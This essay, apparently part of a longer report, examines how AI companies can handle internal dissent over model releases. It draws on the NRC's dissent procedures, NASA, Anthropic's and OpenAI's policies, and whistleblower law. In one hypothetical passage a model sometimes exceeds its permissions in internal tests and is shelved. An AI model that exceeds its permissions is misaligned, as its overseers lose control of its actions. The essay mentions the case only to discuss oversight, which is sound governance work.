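So far the value of a warning has depended on its chance of being right. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) gives a reason to want disagreement even when the leader knows more than the people who disagree. In its mathematical model, a decision maker who has information chooses a project, and an implementer who may lack that information carries it out. Both care which project is chosen, and dissent means that they prefer different ones, whether or not anyone raises an alarm.

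An example that leaves out most of their model shows how this can help. Suppose the head of the project has seen the evidence and must choose between releasing and delaying. The option that the evidence favours has an 80 per cent chance of success, and the other has 50 per cent. He is so keen to release that he would accept a chance of success 20 percentage points lower to do it. His team works less hard on an option it dislikes, which lowers that option's chance of success by 20 points.

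If the team is as keen to release as the leader is, he will release even when the evidence favours delay. Releasing would then have a 50 per cent chance of success, but his own preference makes that worth as much to him as a 70 per cent chance of succeeding by delaying. A delay that the team carried out half-heartedly would succeed only 60 per cent of the time. If the evidence favours each option half the time, always releasing succeeds in 65 per cent of cases.

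Now suppose the team would rather delay. When the evidence favours delay, a release would succeed only 30 per cent of the time, so the leader delays and has an 80 per cent chance of success. When the evidence favours release, he releases, and the reluctant team still succeeds 60 per cent of the time. His average success rate rises to 70 per cent because he now follows the evidence. His decisions also become more believable, because the sceptical team can infer from a release that the evidence supported it. The keen team could not infer this, since he would have released anyway.

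The drawback of dissent in the model is that it lowers the implementer's motivation. If working on a disliked option took off 40 points instead of 20, the sceptical team's average would fall to 60 per cent, and the leader would do better with a team that agreed with him. The best amount of dissent therefore depends on how much worse the work gets when people don't believe in it.

Landier and colleagues offer a theory, not evidence about real companies, and it only partly fits the evaluator's case. In their model the decision maker has the information, but the evaluator may know more about the tests than the head of the project. The sceptics in the model have power over the decision maker because he needs their effort. If he can easily replace them with enthusiasts, he can go back to ignoring the evidence. Scarce researchers are harder to replace, so the argument may apply better to an AI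 company than to most employers.

### Examining one warning

The head of the project can examine the evaluator's warning properly in a few days. He should start by writing the warning down in his own words and asking her to correct it until she accepts it. If he writes that she thinks the model is dangerous, she might change this to say that the model may be able to break into a network given several hours, and that nobody has checked because the company dropped its four longest tasks.

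He can investigate the second version. He also learns from the exchange what kind of alarm she is raising, since she might instead have reported a broken rule or objected to the whole project.

Before anyone runs a test, they should agree what evidence would change each side's mind. She might accept the release if the model fails three attempts at each of the four tasks, and he might agree to delay if it succeeds even once. Agreeing this early makes it harder for either of them to explain away an unwelcome result, and lets them check whether the test is big enough. If the model could do these tasks one time in five, it would fail all 12 attempts only about 7 per cent of the time, so 12 failures would be strong evidence against a success rate that high. But if it could do them one time in 20, it would fail all 12 more than half the time. To rule out that rate equally well, they would need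 about 52 attempts. They should therefore decide whether a one-in-20 success rate would be acceptable before they choose the number of attempts.

Someone without a stake in the answer should examine the warning. The head of the project has promised a release date, and the evaluator who raised the warning has put her reputation behind it, so neither is ideal. An evaluator from another project might be suitable if her pay and promotion don't depend on this release and she can see the same data. For a very serious warning, it is worth paying for a second group to work separately, as Ord suggests. A small company may have no impartial expert. It could then let the evaluator and the head of the project each choose an examiner, and ask the two examiners to write down where they differ.

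The leader also has to set a deadline for the answer that falls before the decision it is meant to inform, such as the release of a model. He should say in advance what will happen if the examiner runs out of time. He could delay the release, or release the model without network tools until the examiner finishes. If he decides to go ahead anyway, he should say so openly and put his name to the decision, instead of just letting the deadline pass.

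Finally, he should answer in writing. The answer should repeat the warning in the wording she accepted, and explain what the examiner did and found, and what the leader decided and why. It should also say what remains uncertain, as the Los Alamos physicists did when they described the weak points in their own argument, and what new result would reopen the question. He might write that the model failed all 12 attempts, that the release will go ahead, that a success rate of a few per cent is still possible, and that the company will withdraw network access if a customer or tester sees the model complete such a task.

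She may read this and still think that 12 attempts were too few. The head of the project can't settle that fairly on his own, because he set the release date and accepted the result, so his answer should name someone who can overrule him. A company can arrange this through a standing review procedure.

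## How can dissent be built into a safety review?

A safety review determines whether a company may train a system further, use it internally or release it. If the review has no procedure for handling disagreement, the evaluator in the invented case has to rely on the fairness of the man she is criticising. A written procedure can establish who must answer her, how soon, and who will see the answer, before anybody knows which researcher will object to which release.

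The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has two procedures for handling dissenting opinions from its own staff. Dissenting opinions here are disagreements with a technical or safety decision that someone puts in writing and the organisation has to answer. The NRC has surveyed people who used the procedures and collected hundreds of complaints about them, so there is some evidence of how they work in practice.

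### Objecting before the decision

Before the NRC issues an official document, such as an inspection report, it asks a list of staff to sign the draft to show that they agree, which it calls concurrence. In its directive on the non-concurrence process, the NRC (2020) explains what staff can do if they don't want to sign.

Employees can object formally if they wrote the document, contributed to it, reviewed it or appear on the list. Other employees may ask a manager for permission to object, but contractors can't use the process. Objectors must normally talk to their supervisor first, because the NRC expects conversation to settle most disagreements. If that conversation doesn't settle the disagreement, they have about five business days to fill in the first part of a form, where they explain what is wrong with the document, what effect this could have, and what they would do instead. They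 can also tick a box to request a written evaluation.

The supervisor signs the second part to confirm that they have read the objection, and may also join it. The form then goes to an approver, normally the senior manager directly above whoever will sign the document. The approver picks a neutral coordinator, who summarises the objection and lets the objector correct the summary. If the objector has asked for an evaluation, the coordinator then records what the agency did about the objection and why, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow.

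Everyone on the list then receives the completed form, and those who have already signed may withdraw their agreement. A manager therefore can't collect nine signatures and hide the tenth person's doubts from the other nine.

The document normally has to wait until the approver signs the form. Managers should adjust the schedule if necessary, and they may not hold the objector responsible for the delay. If the document goes to the agency's top official or to the commissioners who lead it, the form must go with it.

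The approver can reject every point the objector makes, and the objector must still do any work that the decision requires. But managers may not take people off the list to stop them objecting, and if an objector leaves the NRC during the review, it continues with what they wrote on the form. An AI company with this rule would still have to examine an evaluator's warning after she left.

At the evaluator's company, the release would need a memo, and she would be one of the people asked to agree to it. Her objection would go to the project head's manager, and the colleague who thinks eight days of testing was plenty would also have to read it. The company could still release the model on Thursday if the manager answered her by Wednesday evening.

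### Objecting after the decision

Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagree with a decision they had no part in can't use non-concurrence, but they can file a Differing Professional Opinion, or DPO. So can staff whose non-concurrence has failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* gives the example of an inspector who disagrees with a report on the Oconee nuclear plant but did not work on that inspection.

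The NRC's current directive (2023) opens the DPO programme to almost all employees and to contractors. Anyone who submits a DPO must describe the agency's position, their own view, the consequences of ignoring that view, and possible alternatives. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and may suggest people to examine it.

The NRC aims to answer a dissenting opinion within 135 business days, or about 27 weeks. A programme manager has 10 business days to check that the opinion fits the rules, and may spend another 10 trying to settle the matter informally. The agency then has 10 days to appoint a panel, the panel has 75 to write a report, and a senior official has 30 to decide.

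The panel normally has three members, including one from the objector's list if there is one. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from a different office, and can never be the objector's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The other members should have no authority over the objector and, where possible, should have had no part in the disputed position. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the objector before it starts. It should ignore the objector's qualifications and possible motives, so a manager could not answer the evaluator by calling her anxious.

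The weak point is that the panel only advises, and the official who decides normally heads the office that produced the disputed document. This official has to give reasons, but may still decide to leave the document unchanged.

Employees, but not contractors, then have 15 business days to appeal. The appeal goes to the NRC's Executive Director for Operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The NRC aims to finish appeals within 77 business days, and its decision is final.

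When the case closes, the NRC asks objectors whether they want it to consider publishing the file. They can ask for their names to be left out, but management decides what to release. The agency keeps the file for 30 years and lists the case on an internal website so staff can see the outcome. Staff who want to hide their identity from colleagues can ask a manager to file for them, but the NRC can't guarantee it will stay secret.

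### When the answer comes too late

*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute that shows why the timetable matters. One of the two emergency diesel generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant exploded during a test. The reactor's licence let it run for up to 10 days with only one working generator, but repairs would take far longer. The plant's owner asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to allow 21 days, and then 62. The NRC approved both requests, and staff objected by filing differing professional opinions (DPOs).

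Under the 2023 timetable, an opinion filed on the day of such an approval would be answered at least four months after the 62 days ended. A panel could improve the next decision of this kind, but it would be far too late to affect this one. Under the directive, senior officials must act on an opinion that seems to point to an immediate danger to the public, and reviews can be faster, but these exceptions help only if the officials already take the warning seriously.

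An AI company would have the same problem. Twenty-seven weeks after Thursday, it may already have replaced the model. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can at least withdraw the model when a late review finds a danger. It can't do that if it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, because other people will have downloaded them. Hearing objections before a release therefore matters more when the release is harder to undo.

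A slow review after the release is still useful for questions that will come up again, such as whether eight days of tests can ever replace three weeks. A panel could spend two months comparing short and long tests on older models, and its answer would apply to every later release.

### Do NRC staff use these procedures?

NRC staff rarely file non-concurrences. The agency's chart of the number filed each year from 2007 to 2019 has a scale that stops at 25. The NRC makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year, according to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal review (Harrison, 2018), so at most about one decision in a hundred drew a formal objection.

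The low figure could mean that staff settle nearly everything by talking, or that they are afraid to file. Harrison points out that nobody can count the disagreements people resolve in ordinary conversation. He also warns against treating a rise or fall in filings as a sign of success, since either can happen for good or bad reasons.

For his review, Harrison interviewed senior managers, people who had filed objections, people who had judged those objections, and outsiders including power companies and the Union of Concerned Scientists. These interviews, together with earlier surveys and assessments, produced more than 400 concerns and more than 200 suggestions. The agency's records confirmed the complaints about slowness but contained no data to confirm or refute the others.

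In his account, an objection that ought to change a decision will do so only if someone files it and the process then reaches the right answer. Suppose a company's staff file only two in ten of their valid objections, and its panel judges nine in ten of those correctly. The procedure catches 18 per cent of valid objections. A weaker panel that judges seven in ten correctly would catch 42 per cent if staff filed six in ten. Improving an already careful panel may therefore help less than making people more willing to use it.

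### Do they trust them?

The NRC's surveys seem to contradict each other. The NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 people still at the agency who had filed DPOs, and nine replied. All nine reported that management had heard their views, and eight thought the panel had been knowledgeable, independent, impartial, timely and thorough enough.

The results for non-concurrence were much worse. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey from the previous year in which three quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews after objecting. In the same survey, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, and 25 per cent thought they had missed a promotion because they had objected.

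Neither survey is strong evidence. The first left out people who had filed a DPO and then left the NRC, who may well have been the least satisfied. Percentages like those in the second depend heavily on who is in the group. If 40 people object and eight of them report some kind of harm, "three quarters" means six people if the group is those eight, but 30 if it is everyone who objected. The participants also reported what they believed, and an objection is not always the cause of a poor review that follows it.

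Both results could still be accurate, because a panel from another office can give someone a fair hearing while the supervisor whose work they criticised writes their next performance review. An independent panel doesn't protect the objector's career unless someone also checks how the objector is treated afterwards.

The NRC investigated further and in January 2018 circulated a 100-page study of reprisals among its staff. The author, Renee Pedersen, had managed both procedures for many years and retired that month. Lochbaum (2018) stated his conclusion in his title, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. Utility Dive describes a chilled work environment as a culture in which employees expect to suffer for raising concerns about important matters. Lochbaum wrote for an advocacy group that watches the NRC critically, but the study came from inside the agency.

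In June 2018 the NRC's Executive Director assigned staff to work on the problem, and the NRC later had to report its progress to Congress. The current DPO directive draws on the study. In June 2025, former commissioners, senior leaders and staff were still discussing how to improve both procedures at a workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). An AI company that adopts similar procedures should expect to spend years building employees' trust in them.

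Harrison's review may help explain the distrust. The people he asked widely agreed that the NRC would keep these procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer. That intention is decent, but staff who had watched a procedure change nothing for ten years would reasonably suspect pseudo-voice. A company should tell its staff how many objections changed a plan, and investigate if the number stays at zero.

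### What NASA and others do differently

NASA separates programmatic authority from technical authority, according to Harrison. The manager who answers for a project's cost and schedule therefore does not have the final say on its technical requirements. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia had recommended that an independent engineering authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, control technical requirements and any exceptions to them.

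This division addresses the evaluator's problem earlier than a dissent procedure can. If someone else had controlled the testing requirement, the head of the project could not have cut testing from three weeks to eight days on his own. He would have had to ask for an exception and show that eight days was enough. However, the technical authority may be less independent than it looks if its budget and promotion depend on an executive who also wants the release.

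NASA also lets people submit differing views anonymously and has an ombudsman, an official who helps settle complaints without taking sides. It measures how well its dissent process works only through questions in staff surveys. Its rules are worth copying for their logic, but there is little evidence about their results.

Harrison also compared the NRC with three other organisations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows non-concurrence only with certain internal directives, and only over "serious operational or legal concerns" or substantive flaws in the process. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires decision makers who go against a recommendation to explain why in a memo. The drug company Pfizer has an ombudsman and focuses on whether people comply with rules.

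The FAA's limit would spare managers some weak objections, but people often disagree about whether a concern is serious. NRC managers rejected any such limit, preferring to let everyone use the process and to spend less effort on minor issues. That fits the earlier arithmetic on inquiries, in which a warning with a very small chance of being right still deserved an hour's reading and a short reply.

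The FDA's staff survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions much more visible, and Harrison recommended that the NRC do something similar. The results may have improved for other reasons. Still, making differing opinions visible takes little effort, and colleagues who can read an objection and the response to it don't have to rely on rumours about what happened to the objector.

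### Appointing someone to object

A company could avoid exposing anyone by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each release. The experiment by Nemeth and colleagues mentioned earlier counts against relying on this, because sincere dissent improved a group's thinking more than a devil's advocate did. One likely reason is that colleagues can discount an argument if they know the speaker would have made it about any model. Someone who is worried will also go back and check the results after the meeting, which an appointed critic may not do.

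The premortem, popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, puts less pressure on any one person. Before a decision, the team imagines that the project has already failed, and everyone writes down why. At the evaluator's company, ten people might each spend five minutes explaining why the model broke into a customer's network. Three of them might write that nobody ran the long tests. The evaluator would then learn that others share her concern, without anyone having to challenge the head of the project.

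A premortem collects reasons for concern but doesn't oblige anyone to investigate them. A leader could run one sincerely and still release the model on schedule without investigating any of them. It works better as a way to find objections early, which someone must then put into the review and answer. Appointed critics can be useful in the same limited way, especially when nobody in the room has a sincere objection.

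### How Anthropic handles internal disagreement

Frontier developers have their own review procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out how staff views reach the company's leaders. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and some it uses only internally. The report covers what the models can do, how the company limits the danger, and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's experts write a draft, and the company asks staff for feedback, particularly on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders as well.

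The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about the models. After approving a report, they must share it, their decisions and the internal feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

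Under Anthropic's policy, disagreement expressed as feedback must reach the board, which is more than many organisations promise. But the board normally sees it after the decision. The policy also doesn't require anyone to answer the person who disagreed, so a researcher's careful feedback could reach the board in full without the researcher ever learning what the chief executive thought of it. At the NRC, an objector who asks for a written evaluation gets one before the agency issues the document.

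If the company's case for going ahead depends largely on comparing its own risks with those that other developers impose anyway, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report themselves. This puts a check on the argument that a less careful rival would build the same system. The check would be stronger if the policy required them to hear from someone who rejects the comparison.

Timing is also a weakness, because Risk Reports do not accompany each new model. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the feedback procedure covers only Risk Reports. An evaluator worried about a release on Thursday might not be formally asked for her views for another three months. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must consider whether some of the decisions it made about internal use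 since the last one still seem reasonable. Few procedures make leaders re-examine their own decisions in this way, and this requirement could usefully cover public releases as well.

Anthropic makes firmer commitments to staff who think it has broken its policy. It promises to investigate their reports promptly, document what it finds and update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. The evaluator would therefore be in a stronger position if she could point to a rule requiring three weeks of tests. If the policy left the length of testing to the head of the project, she would be disputing a judgement, and the company has promised much less in such cases.

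Staff can only challenge a safety review if they are allowed to read it. Anthropic says it will share complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly edited versions with all staff with regular clearance. This gives many people the chance to notice a weak argument, and lets staff outside the project judge whether the public version leaves out something important.

Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four times by 8 July, about once every five weeks. The company may be learning from experience, and it publishes each set of changes. But a researcher who wants to rely on a rule has to check that it is still in the policy.

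### When outsiders must look

Anthropic gives outside reviewers a clearer right to disagree than it gives its own staff. The reviewers receive almost the whole Risk Report and must say in writing whether they reject any of its main claims, and why. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. It can stop them from revealing confidential information but not from criticising the report or the company's conduct during the review.

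Reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. They also shouldn't depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for their income. The Trust has to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment. It says it will try to complete reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, but it doesn't yet promise to, so reviewers may publish a serious objection after the company has acted.

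Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The second condition depends heavily on how "highly capable" is defined.

In the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model met the definition if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July, a model could meet it in two ways. It qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress is running at double its previous rate, the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration seems likely.

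Reasonable people could disagree about every part of this judgement. One researcher may see a model doing most of her team's work and think Anthropic has crossed the line, while another sees the model fail whenever a project changes direction. Anthropic makes the judgement itself, and if it finds that it has not crossed the line, it does not have to call in outside reviewers. A dissenting opinion would be especially valuable to the board here, because there may be no outside reviewers to check the company's answer.

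A company could ask its researchers whether a model has reached such a threshold, but it should decide beforehand how to handle minority answers. Suppose 20 researchers answer and four say yes. If managers then talk only to those four, and two change their answers, the share saying yes falls from 20 to 10 per cent without any new evidence about the model. The four may have misunderstood the question, but so may some of the 16. A fair follow-up would question people on both sides, ideally through someone who doesn't manage them, and report the first answers as well as the final ones.

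### When a test stops a release

Leaders can stop a release without anyone filing an objection. Suppose a new model sometimes exceeds its permissions in internal tests, and the company shelves it a few weeks before its planned release. An outsider could not tell from this whether any researcher had objected, or whether an objection had made a difference.

Such a decision would be some evidence that the company will give up a valuable release date because of its own test results, but little evidence of how it treats dissent. A bad result is much easier to act on than the evaluator's warning about tests that nobody finished. A rule that blocks any model which fails its tests would not have helped her, because the model she warned about had passed every test the company ran.

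Researchers therefore need a way to object to the test plan as well as to the release. They could object to the plan weeks earlier, when a longer test would cause little disruption and nobody has announced a release date. The head of the project would also find it harder to drop the four longest tasks if he had to send the change back to everyone who had agreed to the original plan.

### A procedure that fits into a week

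An AI company could combine the best parts of these systems without copying the NRC's timetable. It would start with a short release memo stating what the company tested, what it left out and why it considers the model safe. The people who ran the tests would be among those asked to agree to the memo, and managers could not remove them from that group for disagreeing.

An evaluator who disagreed would write a one-page objection, and someone senior to the project head would have two working days to answer it. If the objection was serious or complicated, that person would call in two examiners from other projects, one from a list suggested by the evaluator. The release would wait for the answer unless the chief executive decided in writing to go ahead without it. Everyone who had signed the memo would then see the objection and the reply, and could change their minds. The board would receive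 both before the release if the possible harm was severe, and otherwise in a regular summary.

This would not take much expert time. Suppose the company makes 30 such decisions a year and six of them draw an objection. If each objection takes two examiners two days each and a senior manager half a day, the total is 27 working days, or roughly an eighth of one person's working year.

Delay could cost far more. In the earlier example, an inquiry was worth about $1 million on average after allowing for false alarms, and a single day's delay would cancel that benefit by costing the same amount. The company should circulate the memo at least a week before the release, so that most objections can be answered without moving the date.

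The procedure could also fail in ways that are harder to notice. Managers could learn to write replies that mention every point without examining any. Researchers could file objections to delay a project they dislike, although managers can answer a weak objection with a short reply. Or the company could start treating a blank form as proof of safety, when people may simply have stopped filing objections.

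To guard against this, someone outside the project could reread a few closed cases each year, including some in which the objector lost. They would check whether the reply dealt with the actual objection and whether later evidence supported it. They would also compare the objectors' later pay, duties and promotions with those of similar colleagues who had signed. The NRC's experience suggests that this last check matters a great deal, because the whole chain of command can see from the evaluator's name on the form who held up the release.

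## What do reporting policies and the law protect?

A researcher who objects under her own name risks getting a bad review or being fired, and a dissent procedure can't remove that risk. Harming an employee's position because she raised a concern is called retaliation. AI companies promise in their reporting policies not to retaliate, and some governments forbid it. A report that the law forbids an employer to punish is called a protected disclosure. How much protection the researcher gets depends on what she reports and whom she tells.

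### Shares in exchange for silence

Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned, if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. American employers often ask for such a promise, called a non-disparagement agreement, in return for severance pay, but OpenAI's terms put far more money at stake. For example, a researcher earning $400,000 a year with $2 million in vested shares would lose $100,000 by turning down three months' severance pay, but refusing to sign at OpenAI could have cost her the $2 million.

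OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public in May 2024. It also released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

A second dispute concerned regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with a regulator, though the company insisted it had never tried to stop staff from raising them. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In a letter to Sam Altman, US senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested such permission since 2023 and whether OpenAI had granted it.

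Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. One of its co-founders said in 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested shares. It began removing them that June and promised not to enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal they had signed. One former employee replied that theirs had very clearly forbidden it, and that Anthropic had since released them from it. Secret agreements do extra damage because outsiders can't tell whether a former employee has no complaints or has promised not to voice them.

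### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, a group of current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". It demanded four commitments from AI companies. They would not forbid people to criticise them over risks, or punish that criticism by taking away money the critics had earned. They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff raise concerns openly, as long as the staff protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

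The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept because the employee would decide for herself when the other routes had failed, and nobody can take back a mistaken leak. If the leak described how to make a model dangerous, it could cause the harm she feared. But a company that controls every permitted route can suppress a warning in all of them.

AI companies have largely accepted the first demand, but not the fourth. In its statement on its reporting policy, OpenAI (2026) says current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. It gives national security as a reason.

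### Two reporting policies

OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024 and replaced it in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows staff to report misconduct or an AI safety concern, and the company handles the two very differently.

OpenAI counts fraud, harassment and other breaches of the law as misconduct, along with intentional breaches of its own rules on developing, testing and using AI safely. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. The company checks for conflicts of interest before choosing investigators, who collect documents and interview the people involved. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days, unless circumstances are unusual, and later learn the outcome as far as privacy and the law allow.

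OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as a good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. It prefers staff to discuss these concerns in their ordinary work, but they can take one to its Compliance team at any time, openly or through an anonymous line. With help from experts, Compliance checks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It may conclude that this is the case, or pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline for the review and shares the outcome only as far as it considers appropriate.

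It makes sense to treat misconduct reports and technical warnings differently. Interviews can settle whether someone forged an expense claim, but not whether eight days of testing are enough. People might also become afraid to make technical decisions if every disagreement could lead to a misconduct inquiry. But this leaves a researcher with a difficult technical warning with no date by which she can expect an answer.

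OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, to include isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Without that exception, anyone expecting a bad review could file a concern first and claim protection. But many objectors at the US nuclear regulator reported poor reviews, and it is hard to prove that a manager's criticism is dishonest. For certain kinds of complaint, OpenAI may ask about retaliation 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, but a missed promotion could come much later.

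Anthropic's published policy is narrower. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, explains in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published at the time. Staff can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX, which supplied the data for Stubben and Welch's study.

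These reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Neither is clearly independent. The officer is responsible for carrying out the policy, so a report that someone has broken it may reflect badly on him. The president, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister. Anthropic has promised its board quarterly updates, which make it harder for either of them to suppress a complaint.

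By July 2026, Anthropic had described three channels for safety concerns. The first is for emergencies involving harmful uses of its products, the second is a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the third is an anonymous channel specifically for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Which alarms get an answer?

Suppose first that the evaluator in the invented case reports that the head of the project broke a rule by stopping the tests early. At OpenAI, if he knew the rule and ignored it, she is reporting misconduct and should hear back within 30 days. If he misread the rule, her report may be only an AI safety concern. OpenAI's examples of such concerns include failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. She can't know whether he broke the rule on purpose, so she should say in her report that the breach may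 have been intentional.

At Anthropic, it would matter which document contained the rule. The thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. They do not cover hacking, which falls under the Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet Anthropic's legal obligations. Cutting short a hacking test might therefore break the framework but not the policy. Anthropic's description of its anonymous reporting channel mentions only the policy, though the company may well accept reports about either.

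Now suppose the rules let the head of the project stop early, so she is disputing his judgement of the risk. As written, OpenAI's process fits this warning fairly well, since Compliance would ask whether the people deciding had enough information, and she thinks they did not. But Compliance could find that those people knew about the dropped tasks and chose to go ahead, then close the matter without anyone running the tasks. At Anthropic she could use the general forum or comment on the next draft Risk Report, but the company doesn't promise to reply to either.

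An objection to the whole project gets the least protection. OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, sound reasons and a proper debate. If so, their disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. That is fair, since no company can reopen its purpose each time an employee objects to it. OpenAI still promises not to retaliate against the employee if she reasonably believes a safety concern needs more attention, so it protects her job more than her objection. At Anthropic, the general forum is the only one of the three channels that seems suited to an objection like this.

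Even the best-protected warning might not affect the release. The nuclear regulator normally postpones a document when someone objects to it, but OpenAI does not promise to postpone a launch while it looks into a report. By Thursday, the evaluator could have received a prompt acknowledgement of her misconduct report, but customers could already be using the model.

### How outsiders rate the policies

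In AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the group called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier company. It had earlier sent OpenAI 13 recommendations, and found that the company had now addressed eight of them at least partly, including three of the five it considered critical. (OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received them.)

AIWI still found serious gaps. The policy contains no right of appeal, and it is unclear how independent Compliance is from the company's lawyers and executives. Employees may also be unable to enforce OpenAI's promises in court. American technology companies usually hire people "at will", which lets the employer fire them for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid, and a general promise in a policy may not change that. AIWI campaigns for stronger protections, so it has a reason to look for gaps,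 but anyone can check most of its criticisms against the published text.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared eight companies on the quality of their whistleblowing policies in November 2025, before Anthropic had published its policy or OpenAI had revised its own. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2, xAI 1.0, Alibaba 0.5, and both DeepSeek and Z.ai zero.

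The three leading companies scored between 7 and 9 for covering AI safety, but no company scored above 3 for how it investigates reports. Every company scored zero for letting people appeal and for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation. OpenAI also scored zero for acknowledging reports within a week, though its new policy would partly correct this.

The scores depend partly on what the companies said about themselves, and some of the scores are doubtful. OpenAI scored 10 for protecting people who go to the media when other routes have failed. In its survey answers, published by the Future of Life Institute, the company claimed to protect outside disclosures under every condition listed, but its explanation mentioned only government agencies. Its 2026 policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct and includes protection for going public only in an appendix for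 the European Union. Google's first place is also questionable. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page calling on companies to publish their policies, cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' reporting systems that put Google in the bottom three.

The companies have said little about why they keep their policies private. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI gave no reasons. Google told the Institute that its policy was public, but it was referring to its general code of conduct. Anthropic said it would share more soon, and published its policy the following month. AIWI argues that these documents contain no trade secrets. That seems right, though a company might still worry that employees would hold it to every sentence. Transformer reports that one AI company, which it does not name, answered AIWI's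 campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

### California's law

California passed the first state law in the United States to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic supported the law and, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), praised it for balancing whistleblower protections and other safety requirements with flexibility for developers.

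The law protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

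These limits exclude many people and warnings. The law almost certainly covers the evaluator, because assessing such risks is her job, but it might not cover an engineer who found the same problem while repairing a server. An earlier bill, SB 1047, defined employees more broadly and, as Transformer notes, set lower thresholds for what they could disclose, but California's governor vetoed it.

The evaluator's warning might not qualify either. In the earlier arithmetic, a break-in by the model would cause $500 million of harm, half the law's threshold. She would instead need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the Act, perhaps by failing to follow the safety framework it had published. A report of a broken rule is therefore the easiest to protect, provided the rule comes from the published framework and not just an internal memo. A disagreement about risk qualifies only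 if the possible harm is enormous, and a general objection to building such models probably isn't specific enough.

The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly progress updates to the person who made the report. They must report quarterly to their officers and directors, and tell employees about their rights every year. AIWI pointed out that OpenAI's policy doesn't mention the monthly updates, the quarterly reports or the annual notice, though the company may provide them anyway. OpenAI has to follow the law whatever its policy says, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know to expect a monthly update.

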